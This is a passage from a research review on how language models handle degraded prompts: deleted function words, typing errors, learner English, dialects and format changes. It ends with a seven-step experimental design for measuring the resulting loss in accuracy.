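If a model has learned to recognize a task partly by sentence structure, deleting words should lower its accuracy even when the meaning survives. The telegraphic rule of Adeyemi and colleagues shortens the vague statement about Paris to "Paris is generally understood have fundamental association". The rule deletes three words, but only the first of the original's seven overlapping four-tag sequences remains. "Where is Paris located?" would keep its structure because the rule deletes none of its words.

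Shaib and colleagues did not test prompts with deleted words, so this is a prediction. Their closest test was paraphrasing, which also changes a sentence's structure but keeps its meaning. It lowered accuracy by 40 points in the smallest instruction-tuned model, 17 in the middle one and 10 in the largest. Their tests with swapped structures are a worse guide, because a swapped structure points the model towards a wrong answer, whereas a sentence with words deleted may not resemble any structure the model learned. The loss is likely to be smaller for a current assistant, because training made structure unusually informative for the models they tested. Strong models could read BabelTele, which has few ordinary English sentence structures, though the questions about it were in normal English.

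Arithmetic problems provide some support. In *Syntactic Blind Spots*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) took problems that five small models had failed and had a language model reword them to match the sentence structure of problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, Llama's accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.3% and Mistral's from 48.3% to 59.7%. But the models retried only the problems they had failed, so their scores could not fall. The rewording may also have made the problems easier. In one example, it replaced an introduction about Luke's time at the beach with a direct description of his sandcastle. The experiment had no comparison group of problems reworded with a different structure, so it can't show that the familiar structure caused the gains.

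Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model on the same facts, in sentences that name the kind of fact, such as "Paris belongs to the country of". In the first copy's training data, countries would always appear in one sentence shape and genres in another. In the second copy's data, the same shapes would be spread evenly across both topics. Both copies would then be tested on sentences without function words, which neither had seen in training. A reader can still work out what to supply after "Paris belongs country". If the first copy lost more accuracy than the second, the extra loss would have to come from its reliance on shape or on the function words that go with it. Replacing "of" with another preposition would help separate these two causes, because it changes the word but keeps the part-of-speech tags.

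An experiment could also vary the strength of the link, using the method in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025). There, questions about one attribute, such as a person's profession, follow a fixed template with a probability that the experimenter sets. As that probability rose, models failed more often on questions about people that they should have been able to answer. In a deletion experiment, the extra loss should also grow with this probability.

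Tülu 3 would allow an easier test with a less obvious prediction. Its false denials of true inventions depend on questions that begin "When did", so a fragment such as "Franklin lightning rod invention year" might avoid them. If so, stripping the prompt would raise accuracy by removing the sentence structure that misled the model.

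## Faulty instructions as users write them

Users mistype words, write in a second language or leave out whatever seems obvious to them, but few delete words by a rule. The resulting faults can occur anywhere in a prompt, including the instruction, which many of the deletion experiments left intact. A misspelt instruction usually keeps its meaning, so if a model fails on it, the likely cause is the unfamiliar form. If a model fails on a hurried fragment, missing information may also be a cause.

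Few studies show whether a model that responds badly to a faulty prompt misread the task or understood it and answered differently.

### Can a program tell whether a model obeyed?

IFEval, a test introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), measures whether models follow explicit instructions that a program can check. One of its prompts asks for an itinerary for a trip to Japan, written in a Shakespearean style and without commas, so the program searches the response for commas. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) reports 25 types of instruction in about 500 prompts. Strict scoring counts any deviation as a failure, while loose scoring allows small ones, such as an opening "Sure, here is the answer:" before correctly formatted data.

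IFEval would suit an experiment on stripped prompts because it can detect the loss of a small word such as "not". The keyword rule of Adeyemi and colleagues reduces "You are not allowed to use any commas in your response" to "allowed use commas response", and a model that took this literally would fail the check. The same prompt also asks for a trip to Japan and a Shakespearean style, but the program doesn't check for these. A high score therefore wouldn't show that the model had recovered the whole task.

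Kodavali and Singh (2026) report in *LANTERN* that performance fell by 2.85% on altered IFEval prompts. They changed what the instructions asked for, not how well they were written, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of noisy instructions. For example, a request for two responses became a request for four, and a ban on commas became a ban on semicolons, with matching changes to the checks. One published example asks for a response "in all lowercase letters" but then forbids lowercase letters, and the program checks for capitals. A direct test of faulty instructions would use misspelled or shortened versions of the original prompts and keep the original checks.

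On an ordinary test, a model can score well without using the instruction at all, because it recognises the task from the rest of the prompt. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, exposed this by asking Qwen3.5 models for something unusual, such as an incorrect option, the opposite of a text's sentiment or twice the answer to a sum. Their failure rate is

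$$\text{IFFR} = P(\hat{y}^{\text{ns}} = y \mid \hat{y}^{\text{s}} = y)$$

where $y$ is the ordinary right answer, $\hat{y}^{\text{s}}$ the model's answer under the ordinary instruction and $\hat{y}^{\text{ns}}$ its answer under the unusual one. On one set of reading-comprehension questions, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, still chose the right option 96% of the time when the instruction asked for a wrong one. The largest, with 27 billion, did so 4% of the time.

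These instructions were clean, but the result helps interpret tests with faulty ones. A small model might score just as well with a garbled instruction only because it would have ignored the clean version too. Garbling the unusual instructions would show whether the larger models can still understand them.

### Typing mistakes

Kodavali and Singh did test typing mistakes in another part of their study, but in exam questions rather than instructions. They altered 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in each question and left the answer options unchanged. One altered question began "Which ov thr following fallacies happens which slmeone concludes". The table shows the average drop in MMLU accuracy, in percentage points, for twelve open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

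| Fault in each altered word | 10% of words | 30% of words | 50% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong letter | 1.6 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| Missing letter | 1.3 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| Doubled letter | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

With wrong letters in half the words, the models still retained 74–91% of their above-chance performance. The small models tested by Razzhigaev and colleagues retained only 63–73% on MMLU when stopwords were removed. The set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison, but it makes sense that removing words did more harm, since a reader can repair "slmeone" more reliably than a missing "not". The models probably recognized the task in every version, because a question with lettered options is easy to identify, so their extra errors more likely came from misreading the content.

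Phi-3.5-mini lost the most, 10.6 points. Kodavali and Singh suggest this is because its synthetic and filtered training text contained few typing mistakes. The explanation is plausible, but they also apply it to Phi-4, which lost only slightly more than average on this test.

Some of the study's apparent robustness is spurious. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question, Gemma-2-2B scored 7.4% on clean questions and 22.2% when a tenth of the words had wrong letters. Random guessing would score about 10%, so something must have gone wrong with the clean run.

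Random letter changes are also a crude imitation of real typing errors. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) simulates slips on the keyboard layouts of different languages, and human judges found the results realistic. The slips hurt performance most on tasks that require reasoning or a written answer, and larger models weren't reliably more robust. In Chinese and Japanese, people often type sounds and let a program convert them into characters, so a slip can produce a correctly written but wrong word. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) notes that most research on typing errors concerns English and pays little attention to these conversion errors.

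### Patients' messages

Multiple-choice scores can't show whether a typing mistake changes the advice a model gives. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) studied this by altering patients' messages while trying to keep the medical facts the same. They used 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4 and 147 health questions from Reddit. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered the messages. Llama-3-8B then recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician or get other clinical resources.

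Models can give different advice about the same message on different runs, so Gourabathina and colleagues subtracted this variation. The table shows some of their results in percentage points. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which models diagnosed 1,333 cases in simulated conversations. That experiment left out changes of tone because clinicians had written its cases.

| Alteration | Advice about managing at home changed | Wrongly told to manage at home | Accuracy of diagnosis |
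|---|---|---|---|
| Typing mistakes | +7.0 | +1.8 | −6.5 |
| Extra spaces | +6.4 | +3.1 | −9.1 |
| All lowercase | +6.0 | +4.6 | −7.2 |
| Uncertain tone | +9.8 | +2.3 | not tested |
| Colourful tone | +12.9 | +5.9 | not tested |

In the first experiment, the models seem to have interpreted the task correctly and still gave medical advice, but the advice changed. Extra spaces also led to about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones.

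Some of the changes in advice must have corrected earlier errors, because overall accuracy on the patients' messages stayed about the same. Colourful language might also justify a change by giving a doctor some idea of how bad the symptoms feel, but lowercase letters and extra spaces shouldn't. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reports that a change in language style altered the models' recommendations more than the clinicians'.

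The drop in diagnostic accuracy is harder to interpret, because every alteration had nearly the same effect. Swapping the patient's gender where it was medically irrelevant lowered accuracy in conversation by 7.4 points, slightly more than typing mistakes did. An unnoticed difference between the clean and altered runs could produce such a uniform drop. Rerunning the unaltered cases would show how much of the drop the alterations caused.

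### Second languages and dialects

An English learner's spelling can follow the sounds of another language. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) gives the example of a Polish speaker who writes "Translejt de following lajn from English tu Chinese", with no words missing. Other learners omit articles, choose the wrong word or put their points in a confusing order.

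Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested which of these faults matter. They took Chinese prompts that real users had sent to chatbots and had a model translate each one into English at different levels of skill. The levels ran from 1 to 4 for content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and capitals). Then 34 open-weight models responded to a sample of 5,000 prompts, all for writing tasks. Another model, which could consult a good translation of the original request, rated the responses from 1 to 5.

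Each one-level improvement in a dimension was associated with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the rating. Going from the lowest level to the highest in one dimension would add 0.12 to 0.42 points, compared with about 0.21 for using a model ten times larger. Content and mechanics had the largest effects. Content probably matters partly because a prompt that develops its ideas poorly gives the model less information about the request. Mechanics is mostly a matter of form. Zhou and colleagues conclude that surface mistakes matter less than higher-level qualities, but their own figures for mechanics fit this conclusion poorly.

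Grammar, the dimension closest to telegraphic writing, had a smaller effect. In a second analysis, which compared pairs of prompts with similar meaning, better grammar was even associated with slightly worse responses. These results are mildly encouraging for users who drop articles, but a model imitating learners produced the faults, and the automatic ratings correlated only moderately (0.55) with those of two human judges.

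The overall rating doesn't show whether a model misread the request. Models didn't copy a prompt's spelling mistakes into their responses, but they did mirror its poor organization and limited vocabulary. At least part of the difference in ratings therefore seems to come from how they answered rather than from misunderstanding.

Dialects follow their own grammatical rules, so they are not faulty English. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took exam questions that models had answered correctly in standard American English and rewrote them in other dialects. For Singaporean and African American English, accuracy fell by 5 to 16 points on BoolQ and by 7 to 20 on MMLU. Both dialects can leave out forms of "to be", as telegraphic prompts often do.

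These figures overstate the loss because they exclude questions that a model first got wrong and might have got right in the new version. The average losses over all questions were smaller. Singaporean English raised perplexity the most and also lowered accuracy the most, so unfamiliar form is a likely cause. It is unclear from the scores whether the models misunderstood the questions or understood them but chose the wrong answer.

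### Short queries and clarifying questions

Very short queries are the everyday prompts most like telegraphic ones, but Zhou and colleagues removed most of them. They dropped the shortest 5% of prompts, whose fluency is hard to judge, and kept only 30% of those under 30 tokens. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) comes closer to testing telegraphic prompts by leaving facts out of medical queries. GPT-4o handled different kinds of missing information well. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost accuracy when the patient's data were incomplete, and Gemini 1.5 Flash lost accuracy when the medical history was missing. The missing facts caused these errors, and there is no sign that the models misinterpreted the task.

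If a fragment has two plausible readings, the best response may be a question. Given "Summarise letter my father", a model could ask whether the father wrote the letter or will read the summary. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) suggests that a medical model could ask the patient for clarification when it is uncertain, but gives no figures on how often models do so.

Common scoring methods would penalise a model for asking a clarifying question. Adeyemi and colleagues' scoring program would extract no answer from one, and Zhou and colleagues rated only the first response. The simulated conversations of Gourabathina and colleagues allowed some back-and-forth, yet typing mistakes lowered diagnostic accuracy by about as much (6.5 points) as when the model read a description of the case (7.0 points). This is weak evidence about clarifying questions, because a typing mistake rarely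 makes a case ambiguous. A better test would mix ambiguous fragments with clear ones and count the questions about each, since a model that asks about everything is not much help.

### Where tolerance comes from

A misspelt word reaches a model as an unusual series of tokens, so research on unusual splits may help explain why models tolerate typing mistakes. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, normally splits a word the same way every time. The word "cat" is usually one token, but the same letters could reach the model as "c" and "at". In *Broken Tokens?* (June 2025), Zheng, Liu and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks with prompts split in unusual ways. With random splits, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93% of its original score, Llama-3.1-8B 88% and OLMo-2-7B 73%. With every character as a separate token, they kept 91%, 79% and 62%.

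These percentages compare raw scores and do not adjust for guessing. On MMLU, Qwen's score fell from 71.7% to 64.4% with single characters, so it kept 90% of its original score but only 84% of its lead over chance.

Zheng and colleagues then compared models at successive stages of training, from pretraining on ordinary text to supervised fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses. Models with only pretraining responded to character-by-character prompts with near-gibberish such as "I aam glade tio hear". Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning.

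To find out why, they fine-tuned a small Llama model in several ways and measured what share of the words in its responses were common English words. The share was 79% after normal fine-tuning, 7% when the training examples had no markers between instruction and response, and 18% when the examples had markers but contained passages of ordinary text cut in two. The model evidently needed real pairs of instructions and responses, with a clear boundary between them.

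The pretrained models could read the split text. The pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B repeated oddly split words correctly 91% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version 92%. But neither could reliably tell an oddly split word from a misspelt one. Zheng and colleagues infer that a pretrained model treats the text as full of misspellings and imitates them, while fine-tuning teaches a model to write well regardless of how the instruction looks.

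Part of this probably carries over to telegraphic prompts. A pretrained model might continue a fragment with more fragments, whereas a fine-tuned one would respond in full sentences. Zhou and colleagues' finding that models don't copy spelling mistakes fits this explanation. But splitting a word differently removes none of its letters, so the experiment can't show that fine-tuning helps a model infer a missing "for" or "not".

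If fine-tuning mainly changes how a model writes, it should make little difference when the model only has to pick an option. Kodavali and Singh's MMLU results for four pairs of pretrained and instruction-tuned models fit this. When half the words contained wrong letters, the tuned model retained more of its above-chance performance in two pairs and less in the other two. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* reports that instruction tuning improves scores on clean text but may make models more vulnerable to typing mistakes.

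An earlier study, *Robustness of LLMs to Perturbations in Text* (Singh, Singh and Vatsal, 2024), did include missing words. It compared embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents a text, before and after random damage. On learners' essays, the similarity for an OpenAI model was 98 out of 100 after one kind of damage and 95 after two, while for Llama 3 it was only 50 and 39. The study concludes that such models are robust, but its kinds of damage included swapping words for their antonyms, which ought to lower any measure of meaning. These scores also don't measure whether the model would still carry out the request.

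### Correcting the prompt and training on faults

The obvious remedy is to correct a faulty prompt before the model answers it. Language models are good at this, and Singh and colleagues report record results on correcting learners' grammar. The program that Whitammer and colleagues used to put shuffled words back in order recovered about three quarters of the performance BERT lost on sentence pairs, which suggests how much correction could help.

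No words were missing in that experiment. When a prompt is missing words, the correcting model has to guess them. It might turn "Summarise letter my father" into "Summarise the letter from my father", and the next model would receive a fluent prompt with no sign that a word was missing. Correction is also less likely to help if the same model corrects the prompt and responds to it, because a model that can repair a prompt can probably understand it unrepaired.

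Another remedy is to train the model on faulty prompts, much as Talman and colleagues trained BERT on stripped sentence pairs and recovered part of its lost performance. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four models on many wordings of the same tasks and tested them on new tasks. For the smallest Llama model, the score with the worst wording rose from 0.21 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the larger Llama model, several methods lowered this score.

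The gap between the best and worst wording remained at 40–57% of performance whatever the method. Two more elaborate methods, which push a model to treat equivalent prompts alike, seldom did better than training on varied wordings. But all the wordings were complete, so the experiment doesn't show what training on fragments would achieve.

### Remedies for sensitivity to format

The layout of a prompt can lower a model's score even when the prompt is complete and correctly spelt. For example, "Question:" followed by options A and B may give different results from "QUESTION-" followed by options 1 and 2. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, August 2025) compared remedies for this problem on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using eight models with up to 9 billion parameters. The study varied separators, spacing, capitals and option labels but never the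 words. It measured the spread, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst of ten formats. The table shows how many models had a significantly smaller spread with each remedy than with two worked examples alone.

| Remedy | How it works | Models improved |
|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Subtracts each answer's average score over many items | 6 of 8 |
| Template ensemble | Averages the answer probabilities over several formats | 4 of 8 |
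| Fine-tuning on varied formats | Trains the model on the same examples in different layouts | 1 of 8 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy the most but widened the spread for one model. Batch calibration is essentially the correction used in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's centred accuracy. It assumes that the possible answers are about equally common, and its performance dropped more than that of the other methods when 90% of the items had the same right answer. It also needs many items and access to the model's scores, so someone typing a single question into a chatbot can't use it.

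Part of the sensitivity to prompt format comes from how models state their answers. Seleznyov and colleagues found that when Gemma 2 9B wrote its answer freely, its typical accuracy was 55% and varied widely between formats. When they instead took the permitted answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, accuracy was 66% and hardly varied. Some formats had evidently led the model to write something that didn't match the expected answer. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *Flaw or Artifact?* that sensitivity to prompt templates may be due more to the evaluation than to the models.

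Larger models varied much less. On ten of the tasks, the average spread was 16 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 and 3.2 for GPT-4.1. The spread for the two large models could still reach 8 to 10 points on individual tasks. Seleznyov and colleagues reduced the average spread to 2.8 points for DeepSeek V3 and 1.8 for GPT-4.1 by asking each question in several formats and taking the most common answer. This doesn't require access to a model's scores, but each added format requires another query. It also wouldn't fix a prompt with a missing "not", because the word would be missing from every version.

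## How to measure the loss

GPT-4o solves 74% of arithmetic problems after a filter removes their function words, and Llama-3-8B answers 35% of exam questions correctly without stopwords and punctuation. These scores don't show which model copes better, because the models' scores on the unfiltered prompts also differed, a guess is more likely to be correct on one test than on the other, and the filters removed different words. The table compares the designs of seven studies.

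| Study | What changed | Part of the prompt | Who or what chose the words | Models | Task | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talman and Chatzikyriakidis | Whole word classes removed, or words shuffled | Sentence pairs or evidence, not the question about them | Tag rule | Eight large models | Inference, biomedical questions | Shortcuts and prior knowledge |
| Adeyemi and colleagues | Function words removed, then all but nouns, verbs and numbers | Whole exam question | Tag rule | Four hosted models, four small ones | Arithmetic, yes-or-no, multiple choice | Missing answers count as wrong, and the response limit shrinks |
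| Razzhigaev and colleagues | Articles, punctuation or stopwords removed | Test text | Word lists, or GPT-4o | Four small models without instruction tuning | Exam questions, facts hidden in long texts | Low clean scores, unequal amounts removed |
| Chokshi | Stopwords, padding or word classes removed | Whole prompt | Word lists and tag rules | GPT-4o-mini | Chat requests and exam sets | Scores similarity, not correctness |
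| Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues | Any token the output didn't depend on removed | Unfinished sentence | Program that checked the output | Pythia and OLMo | Continuing a text | Keeps only deletions that succeed |
| Shaib and colleagues | Words replaced or sentence reshaped | Statement or instruction | Researchers and a language model | OLMo 2, Llama 4, GPT-4o | Facts, sentiment, inference | Vague wording, and training that tied form to fact |
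| Kodavali and Singh | Letters changed, doubled or dropped | Question, not the options | Random choice | Twelve open models | Exam questions | Some clean scores below chance |

Only Adeyemi and colleagues removed words from the question itself and then scored the answers of instruction-following models. The evidence on the most practical issue therefore depends heavily on one study, whose scoring program often failed to find an answer in the models' responses.

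### Putting the results on one scale

Retention is the share of above-chance performance that remains when the prompt is altered. It adjusts for differences in clean scores and in the odds of guessing right. In the table, the inference scores are centred accuracy and the rest are raw accuracy.

| Model and test | What remained | Clean (%) | Degraded (%) | Guessing (%) | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
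| GPT-4o, arithmetic | Telegraphic question | 89.8 | 74.4 | 0 | 83 |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | Keywords | 89.8 | 22.1 | 0 | 25 |
| GPT-4o, BoolQ | Keywords | 81.5 | 35.7 | 50 | −45 |
| GPT-4o, MNLI | Nouns and verbs | 81.5 | 48 | 33 | 31 |
| GPT-4o, new cue-free pairs | Nouns and verbs | 94.6 | 76 | 33 | 69 |
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | All but punctuation | 43.0 | 41.9 | 25 | 94 |
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | All but stopwords and punctuation | 43.0 | 35.1 | 25 | 56 |
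| OLMo 2 7B, trained facts | Paraphrase | 92 | 75 | 0 | 82 |

Retention has a simple meaning if a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. If it knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest with a chance $c$ of being right, its expected score $s$ is

$$s = k + (1-k)\,c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{s-c}{1-c}$$

Retention is then $k$ after the deletion divided by $k$ before it. Deleting stopwords and punctuation lowered Llama-3-8B's $k$ on MMLU from 24% to about 13%. Because $k$ is a share of the answers, it cannot be negative. GPT-4o's −45% on BoolQ therefore means that the assumption does not hold there, most likely because the program could not find an answer in many of the responses.

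Even the figures that look sensible aren't fully comparable. After similar deletions, GPT-4o retained 25% on arithmetic, 31% on MNLI and 69% on the new pairs. The arithmetic prompts had lost their question, but the sentence pairs still had theirs. Solving an arithmetic problem also usually requires every number and relation, so one missing word can make it unsolvable, whereas a model can often judge a simple sentence pair from part of its content.

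A low clean score makes retention less precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy $s$ on $n$ questions as $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$. If Llama-3-8B answered all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions, the 95% interval for its 1.1-point loss without punctuation runs from about zero to 2.3 points. Its retention could then be anywhere from 87% to 100%, and a smaller sample would widen that range.

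An experiment that follows the seven steps below would avoid most of these problems. Most of the steps need only a few extra runs.

### 1. State the rule and how much it removes

Experimenters should publish the deletion rule as runnable code, list the words it never deletes, and separately report the share of tokens it removed from the instruction, the supporting text and the answer options. A name such as "caveman" doesn't identify the rule, because one rule with that name keeps "not" and another deletes it.

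Adeyemi and colleagues come close to this. Their telegraphic rule removed about 15 of the 70 GPT-4o tokens per question, or 22%. Chokshi reports the share of tokens each rule removed, from under 1% to 40%. Razzhigaev and colleagues don't report token counts with their accuracy figures, so their deletions are hard to compare.

The experiment should also apply the stripping rule to the question and the supporting text in separate runs, since damage to one may matter far more than damage to the other. It should also include prompts shortened by hand by people who know what they want, to test how closely the rule's output resembles real telegraphic writing.

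### 2. Delete the same number of tokens at random

Any deletion makes a prompt shorter and stranger, so a control that deletes words at random helps show how much of the loss comes from the particular words removed. If random deletion does far more harm than the telegraphic rule, the rule is good at picking words a model can do without. If the two do equal harm, the choice of words hardly matters. If the rule does more harm, function words must matter more to the model than other words, as the theory that models store context in them would predict.

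The control needs some care with numbers. The telegraphic rule removes about 16 of the 64 tokens in the problem about Janet's ducks and keeps all four numbers. A random deletion of 16 tokens keeps all four with probability

$$\frac{48 \cdot 47 \cdot 46 \cdot 45}{64 \cdot 63 \cdot 62 \cdot 61} \approx 0.31$$

so more than two thirds of the random versions would be unsolvable. The telegraphic rule would look good merely for keeping numbers. A second control that also protects numbers, but otherwise deletes at random, would be a fairer comparison.

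Each question needs several random versions, because a single one could happen to drop the most important word. Kodavali and Singh repeated their random typing mistakes with three seeds, and on MMLU the results had average standard deviations of about 0.5 to 1 point. Deleting whole words would probably cause more variation, at least for a single question.

The closest thing to this control in the exam experiments is the milder setting of LLMLingua-2, which removes about as many tokens as the telegraphic rule. Qwen2.5-VL-7B retained 85% of its arithmetic performance with this setting and 60% with the telegraphic rule. But LLMLingua-2 also selects which words to remove, so the comparison shows that a better selection is possible without showing whether the telegraphic rule is better than removing words at random.

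Random deletion would also be a useful baseline for the pruning results. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues pruned 61% of the tokens without changing the continuations, but removing the same share at random would probably change nearly all of them.

### 3. Have someone restore the full prompt

A wrong answer doesn't show whether a model misunderstood the task or failed to carry it out. To separate the two, people who haven't seen the original prompt could write out what they think the stripped version means. The tested model would do the same in a separate run, and judges would compare both interpretations with the original.

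A checklist measures the loss better than a count of matching words. For the letter prompt, the judges would check four things: that the task is a summary, that it concerns the letter, that the father will read the summary, and that the summary must leave out the price. "Summarise letter my father do not mention price" should score badly on the father's role and well on the other three. Restorers should also be able to answer "can't tell", because a fluent guess would otherwise hide the ambiguity.

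If people can restore a stripped prompt but the model can't, the model failed to use information that was still there. If people can't restore it either, the deletion probably removed something essential. Testing the model on people's restored versions would show roughly how much of the loss comes from each cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 90% on clean prompts, 60% on stripped ones and 80% on restored ones. Restoration recovers 20 of the 30 lost points, which suggests that unfamiliar form caused about two thirds of the loss and missing information the rest.

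The model's own restorations are harder to interpret. Asking the model to restore a prompt may make it process the missing words more carefully than it normally would, and it might recall a famous test question instead of inferring the missing words. High restoration scores with low task scores would still show that the model could recover the task but either didn't do so unprompted or did so and then made a mistake.

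Automatic judges should compare only full sentences. Adeyemi and colleagues checked their judging program on 70 pairs of equivalent texts at each level of deletion. It missed 2.9% of the matches at the telegraphic level, 28.6% at the keyword level and 50% when only nouns and numbers were left.

This step would probably have shown Shaib and colleagues that people can't tell which fact even their unaltered statements ask for.

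### 4. Keep the answer format fixed

Every version of the prompt should end with the same intact line, such as "End with 'Answer:' and one letter", and have the same response limit. Otherwise a deletion can lower the score merely by changing how the model presents its answer.

Every accuracy figure should appear with its extraction rate, the share $e$ of responses in which the program finds an answer. If the program marks a share $a$ of all responses correct, the true accuracy lies between $a$, if every missing answer was wrong, and $a + (1 - e)$, if every missing answer was right. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had a clean score of 1.0% on CommonsenseQA with an extraction rate of 3.7%. Even if the program correctly read every answer it found, the true score could be anywhere from 1% to 97%.

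The same calculation can cast doubt on an apparent gain. When Adeyemi and colleagues told Gemma-4-E4B to respond telegraphically, its score on MMLU-STEM rose from 36.5% to 71.9%. The extraction rate also rose, from 49% to 88%, so the true score lay between 36.5% and 87% before the change and between 72% and 84% after it. These ranges overlap, so the model may not have improved. The researchers attribute the gain at least partly to easier extraction.

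For multiple-choice questions, an experimenter can avoid having to extract an answer from the model's response by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the permitted answers. Miller recommends using these probabilities where the test allows it, because they also remove the randomness of a single sampled response. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis scored their open models in a similar way. But a forced choice doesn't show whether the model mistook the prompt for a search query. A complete test would report both the forced choice, which shows whether the model can still tell the options apart, and the free response, which is what a user would see.

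### 5. Leave out the key text altogether

A model may answer correctly without reading the part of the prompt under study, so one condition should remove that part completely. In a test of stripped passages, the model then gets only the question. In a test of stripped instructions, it gets the letter with no request, or the answer options with no question. The score in this condition is usually a better zero point than random guessing.

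The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. With only nouns and verbs left in MNLI's sentence pairs, five models retained 38–47% of their above-chance AUC. But they retained 26–51% with an intact hypothesis and no premise. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report that retention measured from this hypothesis-only baseline was only −8% to 25%. The figure was negative for OLMo 3 32B because it did slightly better with the full hypothesis alone than with both sentences stripped.

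That baseline is harsh because the nouns-and-verbs condition damages the hypothesis as well as the premise. A cleaner comparison would keep the hypothesis intact in both conditions and strip only the premise.

The calculation also becomes unstable when the model barely needs the missing text. For GPT-4o on the biomedical questions, stripped evidence kept an estimated 23% of its value, with a 95% interval from −14% to 50%. In such cases, harder questions would improve the experiment more than a better formula would.

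Running the exam experiments without the question would show how much of the telegraphic score a model could get from the options or the passage alone. Doing the same in Kodavali and Singh's typing experiments would show how often a model could pick the right option without reading the misspelt question.

### 6. Write new items

Old test questions are a particular problem here because a model that has memorised a question could fill in the missing words. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found no sign that memorisation explains the results on sentence pairs. That finding may not extend to GSM8K, whose arithmetic problems have circulated since 2021, or to a restoration test, where remembering the original wording would be a direct advantage.

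People also need to check new items. In that study, the volunteers' labels matched the intended label for 85.6% of the machine-written pairs they judged, so about one pair in seven was unsuitable. On the 32 items that several people labelled, agreement was good, at 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Having several people judge every item would show which ones are ambiguous even with no words missing.

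New items in a test of telegraphic prompts should include everyday requests with conditions a program or person can check, such as "do not mention the price". Sentence pairs and exam questions cover few of the small words that people rely on when they give instructions.

### 7. Compare the answers question by question

A model can get the same average score on two versions of a prompt while getting different questions right. In the table's invented example, a model answers 500 questions from clean prompts and gets 400 right, or 80%. It then answers them again from three other versions of the prompts.

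| Second version | Right both times | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Wrong both times | Second score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same clean prompt | 380 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Telegraphic prompt | 340 | 60 | 55 | 45 | 79 |
| Random deletion of as many tokens | 290 | 110 | 20 | 80 | 62 |

The telegraphic prompts lower accuracy by only one point, but 115 answers, or 23%, change from right to wrong or the reverse, and these changes nearly cancel in the average. Running the clean prompts a second time changes 40 answers, so deletion probably accounts for most of the other 75. An experimenter who reads the changed responses might find that the losses come from prompts missing "by" or "each", and the gains from responses in which the scoring program could now find an answer.

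A user who needs reliable answers may care more about the worst case, the share of questions the model gets right in both versions. That share is 68% for the clean and telegraphic prompts. Some of the drop from 80% is due to chance, since the model gets only 76% of questions right in both of two runs of the clean prompt. A worst-case score needs this comparison with repeated runs of the same prompt, because adding versions can lower the score but never raise it.

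Sadrieh and Štefánik measured something similar with complete prompts, using the lowest-scoring wording for each task. Choosing the lowest-scoring wording for each question is stricter, because different questions may fail under different wordings.

For answers that are simply right or wrong, Miller's paired standard error is very nearly

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{l+g}{n} - \left(\frac{l-g}{n}\right)^2\right]}$$

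where $l$ counts the answers lost, $g$ those gained and $n$ all the questions. In the invented example, with $l = 60$ and $g = 55$, this gives 2.1 points. The 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 3.2. Treating the two runs as if they had used different questions would widen the interval from ±4.2 points to ±5.0.

An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that deletion is harmless. Experimenters should decide beforehand how large a loss they would tolerate, and call the prompts equivalent only if the whole interval lies within that limit. With a limit of two points, the invented result is inconclusive. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses limits of this kind, along with a null test that compares two samples from the same model. The second clean run in the example serves the same purpose as that null test.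 The paper also resamples whole questions when calculating uncertainty, because several versions of one question aren't independent. A test with several random deletions per question should do the same.

Such flips occur in current models. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) tests eight models on prompts containing irrelevant extra text and reports that average accuracy hides changes in individual answers. To check whether the changes were repeatable, it randomly splits the results in half and correlates each question's change between the halves. On MMLU-Pro the correlation ranged from 0.60 to 0.87, so certain questions were consistently affected. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it was 0.89 for Mistral Large 3 but only 0.22 for gpt-oss-120b, whose changes there must have been largely noise.

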